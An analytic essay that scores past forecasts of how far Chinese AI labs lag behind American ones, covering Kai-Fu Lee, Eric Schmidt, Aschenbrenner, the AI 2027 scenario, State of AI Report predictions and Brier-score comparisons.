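Dario Amodei of Anthropic and others did not expect a Chinese model to approach the best American ones until about January 2027, according to Fortune (2026). Whether Kimi K3 proved them wrong depends on what "approach" means. Musk's and Tang's forecasts are unresolved, unless Kimi K3.1 Pro has already settled them in Tang's favour.

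### What insiders know and what they gain

Lab leaders know which of their training runs are going well, how many chips they have and when they hope to release the result. Yao could say from experience that Chinese teams expect to reproduce a method within a few months once someone has shown it works, which is useful evidence about why the lag stays short.

They know far less about their rivals. Tang could only infer what American companies had not yet released, and Amodei had no inside information about Moonshot. They can also be wrong about their own companies because plans change. Z.ai, for example, did not release GLM-5.5 in November as planned. If Tang was thinking of that model in June, his information was good at the time but out of date by the end of autumn.

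Long-range questions are hard for insiders too. Lin recalled that in 2021 Alibaba's chip designers, who needed three years to bring out a chip, asked him whether models would still use the Transformer, the standard design for language models, by then. He told them he did not know whether he would still be at Alibaba. The Transformer was still standard in 2026, so a forecast of no change would have been right, and Lin now regrets not pushing the chip team harder.

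Lab leaders' public statements can also serve their commercial interests. Z.ai had recently listed its shares when Tang spoke in January, and it had released GLM-5.2 only days before his reply to Musk. Sounding confident could attract customers and investors, and his reply carried little risk because it gave no date. Sounding worried can also help labs get resources. The moderator in Beijing ended the panel by calling for more capital and computing power for Chinese AI, and a large American lead strengthens the case for both.

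Anthropic blames China's short lag behind the United States on distillation and loopholes in the export controls. By that reasoning, a short lag justifies tighter controls, while a long one would show that the controls work. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer, so almost any forecast of the gap could be used to support export controls.

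Statements that go against the speaker's interest therefore deserve more weight. Predicting an early Chinese match would have helped Amodei's case for export controls, but he expected a later one. Lin gave his 20% estimate to an audience where, he said, nobody is supposed to pour cold water on things. But he was also explaining how few chips his team had, and a low number supported that point.

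## How past forecasts turned out

Few forecasts about Chinese AI are precise enough to score. Most of the scorable forecasts about how far behind China was or how much it could build underestimated China. Forecasts that China would take the lead have done worse, and the only one that arguably came true did so on a single leaderboard for web development.

### What counts as a forecast

Scoring a forecast requires its wording, its date and an outcome that anyone can check. Many well-known remarks lack at least one of these. In November 2025 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that China was going to win the AI race. *Is China about to win the AI race?* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Huang blamed export restrictions and Western cynicism, among other things, and later walked the comment back. He gave no date and did not define winning, so his forecast cannot be scored.

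When a forecast includes a probability, the usual measure of its accuracy is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives three events chances of 80%, 30% and 10%, and only the first happens. The forecaster's score is (0.04 + 0.09 + 0.01) / 3, or about 0.05, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The score for a single question means little, because events with a 30% chance should still happen three times in ten.

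Most public claims about Chinese AI come without a probability, so they can only be scored as right, wrong or unclear. People also remember striking misses better than dull successes. For example, forecasts in 2025 that China's lag would stay about the same were roughly right, but hardly anyone quotes them. The remembered claims come mostly from famous forecasters, who may be no more or less accurate than others.

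### Kai-Fu Lee and Eric Schmidt

Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and former head of Google China, published *AI Superpowers* in 2018. Fortune (2018) summarised its argument as a shift from an "Age of Discovery", which favoured brilliant researchers, to an "Age of Implementation", in which competent engineers with huge amounts of data would win. China had more than 800 million internet users and therefore the most data. NYU Tandon's *Why China could win the ‘AI superpowers’ war against the US* reports that Lee, while promoting the book, said China could overtake the United States in business AI in as few as two years.

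The words "could" and "as few as" hedge the claim heavily, but if it was a forecast, it was wrong. More than six years later, an article in The Wire China found that China's AI sector was only a quarter the size of America's, and quoted a New York University professor who called the prediction of Chinese leadership premature. The article also described China's record in generative AI as underwhelming. That judgement soon looked out of date too, because the article appeared in January 2025, the month DeepSeek released R1.

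Lee's reasoning has held up no better than his date, because chips and skilled researchers have mattered more for language models than the number of internet users. His claim that a few companies in China and the United States would dominate AI has held up better, since the best models come from those two countries. But the wealth is split much less evenly between them. In the summer of 2026, China's Moonshot was worth about $31.5 billion, while Anthropic and OpenAI were each worth more than a trillion, according to News Anyway's *Kimi K3 AI Model Rattles Markets and Splits Expert Opinion* (2026).

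By May 2024 Lee was running his own AI start-up in Beijing, and he told Fortune (2024), "When GPT-5 comes, we will be steps behind." He was right, whether he meant his company or Chinese developers in general. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and no Chinese model matched it on the ECI for eight months. Lee has since reversed his 2018 forecast for business AI. According to VentureBeat's *Kai-Fu Lee's brutal assessment*, he predicted that the United States will keep its lead in AI for businesses while China dominates consumer apps and robotics.

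Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, has changed his mind more often. In November 2017 he said that the United States would keep its lead for five years and that China would then catch up "extremely quickly", according to the World Economic Forum's *The US is losing to China in the AI race* (2017). He was right about the American lead, since the five years ended in November 2022, the month ChatGPT appeared. The rest of his forecast is harder to judge because he did not say what catching up would mean. China's lag fell quickly, to about four months by January 2025, but Chinese developers have not drawn level.

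In May 2024 Eric Schmidt said that America was probably two or three years ahead, which he called an eternity in his field, as Analytics India Magazine reports. DeepSeek-V2 matched the 14-month-old GPT-4 that same month, so his estimate was about twice the measured lag or more. If the estimate is read as the time China would need to reach the American level of May 2024, it was even further off, because it pointed to 2026 or 2027 and R1 passed that level in January 2025. CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on US-China AI competition* quotes him as expecting the lead to continue "for a while", and it did, although it shrank.

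Six months later Schmidt told an audience at Harvard that the United States was falling behind China, the opposite of what he had said there a year before (The Harvard Crimson, 2024). In an interview about his new book (CEOInterviews, *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*), he admitted that he had been wrong to put the US lead at two years or more. He had concluded from Alibaba's Qwen and another new Chinese model that China had caught up or was very close.

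Schmidt overestimated the American lead in May and underestimated it in November, when he was reacting to models only a few weeks old. OpenAI had released o1-preview in September, and no Chinese model matched it until R1. The lag that Epoch AI measured never fell below four months between 2023 and 2025.

### Forecasts about chips and rankings

Washington's chip controls of October 2022 led to predictions that China's advanced technology industries would be annihilated, according to the World Economic Forum's *Why China’s AI breakthroughs should come as no surprise*. The essay does not name or quote anyone who predicted this, so there is no forecaster to score. The prediction would have been wrong about AI, because Chinese developers were less far behind in early 2025 than in 2023, although the controls probably widened their deficit in computing power.

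The essay is also a good example of hindsight, arguing that China's rapid progress was "all but inevitable" given its investment, education and state planning. Those conditions existed in 2023 too, when Chinese developers were far behind GPT-4. The argument would be more convincing if the essay cited a forecast from 2023 that gave a date.

In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler gave a more precise figure of at most 200,000 Huawei AI chips for the year. That was a quarter of Epoch AI's later estimate, so it was far too low as a guide to how many chips China would get.

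Few forecasts of Chinese AI progress have both a stated probability and a known outcome. One is RAND's question about whether a Chinese model would reach the top three of Chatbot Arena. Forecasters gave this a 30% chance, and a DeepSeek model did reach the top three. Their Brier score was therefore 0.49, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50%. They underestimated China on this question, but one question is not enough to conclude that they were bad at forecasting.

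Metaculus' question about a "frontier" Chinese model before 2027 also resolved as yes, but its definition was too loose for this to count as evidence that forecasters foresaw R1.

In January 2026, Good Judgment Open gave Chinese organisations a 10% chance of leading the Arena ranking on 13 November. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that Google led in early October. If no Chinese organisation was leading on 13 November, the estimate for China has a squared error of 0.01.

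### Leaks, theft and state control

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay on the future of AI. He predicted that unless AI labs improved their security, the main breakthroughs behind artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, would probably leak to China within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026.

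AI Prophecy Index, a website that tracks AI predictions, still listed this forecast as open in April 2026. It found no public evidence that anyone had taken a complete frontier model to China, but it mentioned the distillation campaigns against Claude and the conviction of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, for stealing trade secrets. Neither settles the forecast, because distillation copies what a model does without revealing how its developer trained it, and prosecutors had charged Ding before the essay appeared. The website uses AI to help write its assessments and tells readers to check the sources.

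Outsiders cannot tell whether Aschenbrenner's forecast came true. He predicted that breakthroughs would leak, so the absence of a known model theft would not prove him wrong. An employee can leave a company knowing an important idea, and neither side would announce it. The forecast also assumed that the labs would not improve their security, but they have tightened it since 2024, so this condition no longer fully holds.

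*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, places China's leading AI company, the fictional DeepCent, about six months behind the best American company in mid-2026. The Chinese government then begins to merge the country's AI research around DeepCent, which soon has almost half of China's AI computing power. Chinese developers still fall further behind until China steals an American model in early 2027.

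The predicted lag was about right. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was five months behind on the ECI, give or take two. There is no public sign of the predicted merger. In late November, Moonshot and Z.ai were still separate companies with their own release plans, and Moonshot was looking for computers to rent in Europe. If the government had been pooling half the country's AI chips, it would presumably have given Moonshot access to some.

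The scenario places the theft in early 2027, so that forecast is still unresolved. It also gave little weight to distillation, which has let Chinese developers learn from American models without stealing them. Its authors have since moved their median dates for AGI to around 2030, according to AI Prophecy Index. That change concerns the pace of AI in general and does not affect the verdicts on the scenario's China forecasts.

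### A dispute over failed predictions

A few months after R1's release, a contributor to an online forum popular with AI safety researchers collected statements about China by well-known members of that community. He argued that these people had confidently underestimated the country and had not admitted it. The campaigner Connor Leahy, for example, had said that non-Western countries posed no appreciable risk. Another statement, from an essay, was that China had neither the resources nor the interest to compete with America in developing AGI.

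Several of the people he quoted replied. Leahy said that when he made the remark, about two years earlier, only American companies were driving the race, and that others had joined since. He also objected to being judged on one line from a podcast, because he often thinks aloud and changes his mind. A journalist on the list pointed out that he had not made a prediction. He had written that a long report by a US government commission contained no evidence for one commissioner's claim that China was racing towards AGI, and had added that he was not asserting the opposite.

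Other participants thought the forecasts had mostly held up. They had expected China to follow quickly but not lead, and R1 fitted this because it did not advance the frontier. The critic replied that China had obviously caught up, however people defined a race.

Both sides were partly right, because the statements on the list addressed different questions. The statements that China could not compete were wrong, since a country without the necessary resources could not have come within about four months of the frontier. The statements that China would not lead have been right so far, and the critic's claim that it had caught up was too strong. Claims about what China intends remain unsettled.

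The sentence about "neither the resources nor the interest" combines two of these claims. The claim about resources was wrong, and no one has shown whether the claim about interest was. A company's intentions can also differ from the government's. A Chinese start-up may want to build AGI while officials in Beijing mainly want factories to use AI, so a forecast about what "China" wants is ambiguous.

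The critic asked what evidence would change the others' minds. The journalist suggested looking for a dramatic step by the state, such as moving large amounts of computing power into nationalised projects, and gave the merger in *AI 2027* as an example. By that test, China's government is not visibly racing towards AGI. The test is better than arguing about the word "race", though it could miss a secret programme.

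The list cannot show how often this community was wrong, because the critic was looking for failures, though he also named a few people who had been right or open-minded. A fair count would have to cover everything the community wrote about China before R1.

### One prediction, two verdicts

The State of AI Report predicted in October 2025 that a Chinese lab would overtake the American frontier "on a major leaderboard", and gave Arena and Artificial Analysis as examples. At the launch, Air Street Press' *The State of AI 2025* (2025) said more simply that a Chinese lab would top a global leaderboard.

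Kimi K3 came first on Arena's web development board in July 2026 with a score of 1,679, ahead of Claude Fable 5 with 1,631 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 1,618, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. By the standard Elo formula, its 48-point lead over Fable 5 means users would prefer K3's work about 57% of the time. But K3 solved only about 39% of the hardest FrontierMath problems, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models solved close to 90%.

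K3 did not lead the broad rankings. In the week of its release, it entered the top ten of Arena's overall ranking, according to IT之家, and placed third on the Artificial Analysis index. Moonshot itself said K3 was behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

The State of AI Report nevertheless scored its prediction as a hit. That is defensible, because the original wording specified only "a major leaderboard". Under the report's stricter criteria of July 2026, which exclude wins on narrow subtasks, the prediction was a miss. The scorecard's "partial" grade, defined as a prediction that had the right direction but failed a specific condition, seems the fairest description.

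The report grades its own predictions and advises readers to be suspicious of those it marks partly correct. This prediction was one of only two out of ten from 2025 marked correct, but that grade deserves more suspicion than the partial ones. In October 2026 Benaich, who leads the report, described the frontier as a race between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

The report's own grade also determines who forecast well. In *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions* (October 2025), the blogger thezvi collected probabilities for the prediction, including estimates by two AI models, and set up a market on the platform Manifold that would be settled by the same grade.

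| Forecaster | Probability | Brier score if a hit | Brier score if a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Pro | 74% | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet | 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| thezvi, before seeing the market | 55% | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| thezvi, afterwards | 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Manifold traders | 34% | 0.44 | 0.12 |

If the prediction came true, GPT-5-Pro was the best forecaster and the traders were the worst, but if it did not, the whole ranking is reversed.

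thezvi's reasoning was better than the final 40% suggests. The post said that a Chinese win on Artificial Analysis would be very surprising, and that one on Arena would be less so because a determined lab could tune a model to win votes. Stanford HAI also mentions research suggesting that a high place on Arena may partly reflect such tuning, though this does not show that Moonshot did it. thezvi would have bet heavily against a Chinese lab having the best model at any point in 2026. By early December that forecast looked safe.

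The State of AI Report has graded 69 predictions since 2018, counting 33 as hits, 13 as partials and 23 as misses. Only six mention China, of which two were hits and four were misses. One of the hits was the 2018 forecast of "a significant research breakthrough" by a lab in China. The evidence was a win in a video recognition contest and the training of an image model in four minutes, though not everyone would call these results a breakthrough.

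In October 2024 the report forecast, without mentioning China, that an open-source alternative to OpenAI's o1 would surpass it on a range of reasoning benchmarks. This came true three months later, when the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 beat o1 by less than a point on each of three tests, according to DeepSeek's own results. thezvi considered the forecast an easy call.

Another prediction was wrong only about the date. The 2018 report forecast that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war within a year. It graded this a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to the export controls. The report finds that its misses are more often too early than wrong about the direction.

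### Where forecasters went wrong

The table sorts the main forecasts by subject. "Ability" covers how good Chinese models are and how much China can build, and "lead" covers which country is ahead.

| Forecast | Subject | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidt, 2017: America leads for five more years | Lead | Right |
| Lee, 2018: China could pass America in business AI in two years | Lead | Wrong |
| Schmidt, May 2024: China is two or three years behind | Ability | Lag too long |
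| Lee, May 2024: Chinese developers will be behind GPT-5 | Lead | Right |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024: main breakthroughs leak within two years | Secrecy | Cannot be checked |
| State of AI Report, October 2024: an open model beats o1 | Ability | Right, narrowly |
| Schmidt, November 2024: America is falling behind | Lead | Wrong |
| RAND's forecasters: 30% for a place in Arena's top three | Ability | Too low |
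| *AI 2027*, April 2025: six months behind in mid-2026 | Ability | About right |
| *AI 2027*: the state merges AI research in mid-2026 | Intent | Wrong, on public evidence |
| Kessler, June 2025: Huawei makes at most 200,000 AI chips | Ability | Too low |
| State of AI Report, October 2025: a Chinese lab tops a leaderboard | Lead | Depends on the reading |

All three clear errors about China's ability underestimated it, while both clear errors about who would lead overestimated it. Forecasters therefore seem to have misjudged how different following closely is from overtaking. A follower can copy what has worked, but a leader has to find it first. Forecasters who thought China could not overtake sometimes concluded that it could not follow closely either, and those who saw it following closely sometimes expected it to overtake soon.

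It is less certain that forecasters expect too much after an impressive release. Schmidt's forecast in November 2024 is a clear example, and the trend line that reached a lag of zero on 3 December 2026 is arguably another. But many of the excited comments after a release are about the present or give no date. When K3 topped the web development board, for example, the White House adviser David Sacks wrote that regulation and blocked data centres were "how you lose the AI race", a warning about policy that leaderboard results can't settle.

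The persistence forecast is a baseline for judging these forecasters. In May 2024 the most recent lag was 14 months, the time Chinese developers had taken to match GPT-4. A forecaster who applied that lag to o1-preview in September 2024 would have expected a match in November 2025. R1 came out ten months before that. Schmidt's estimate of two or three years would have put the match between September 2026 and September 2027, an error of 20 to 32 months. The persistence forecast was badly wrong about R1, but its error was about half the error of Schmidt's two-year estimate.

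Persistence has done much better since. A forecast of a constant seven-month lag was off by 1.1 months on average for the American models that Chinese models matched in 2026. Persistence also implies that Chinese models will not take the overall lead, which has been correct on the ECI every year since 2023. No one in the table has a long enough record to show that they can beat persistence. Recorded Future's estimate of three to six months in May 2025 was close to the lag at the time, and repeating that estimate would have worked fairly well.

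### How AI forecasts do in general

Forecasts of overall AI progress are a useful comparison because they are more numerous and more precise than forecasts of Chinese AI. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted how AI would develop during 2025. The respondents were not typical of the public, since most had heard of the survey through a newsletter or social media, and half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030.

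| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

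The forecasters predicted results on two benchmarks well and on two others reasonably well, but underestimated hacking skill by 20 points and revenue by almost half. Epoch AI thinks some of them expected companies to avoid reporting high hacking scores. Even people who believed in very fast progress underestimated it on most of these measures.

The forecasters did less well on yes-or-no questions about danger. They gave a median chance of 60% that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for cybersecurity, 30% for biological and similar weapons, and 65% for models acting on their own. All three ratings rose, giving the median forecasts an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. A fourth question, about persuasion, had no result because OpenAI dropped the category. Forecasts about China could also be left without a result if a leaderboard changes its rules.

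Epoch AI's review included no questions about China, but it suggests one reason why people underestimated Chinese progress. Someone who underestimates AI progress everywhere will expect Chinese models to reach any given level later than they actually do. That person can still be right about how far China lags behind the United States, because they underestimate both countries. Schmidt made a different error in May 2024 when he misjudged the gap between the two.

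The survey's benchmark questions were also easier to learn from. Each had a starting score, a fixed deadline and a numerical answer, so forecasters could see how far off they were and in which direction. A claim that China will "catch up" has none of these features. Good questions about China would specify an ECI score, a date and a rule for what happens if Epoch AI refits the index.

Even with good questions, it takes many results to tell skill from luck. A forecaster who gives 70% to events that happen 70% of the time will have an average Brier score of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for someone who always says 50%. Scores on single questions vary so much that she would need about 80 independent questions before the difference was twice its standard error. Of the twelve forecasts in the table on China, two have both a published probability and a settled result, and one of those results depends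 on who grades it.
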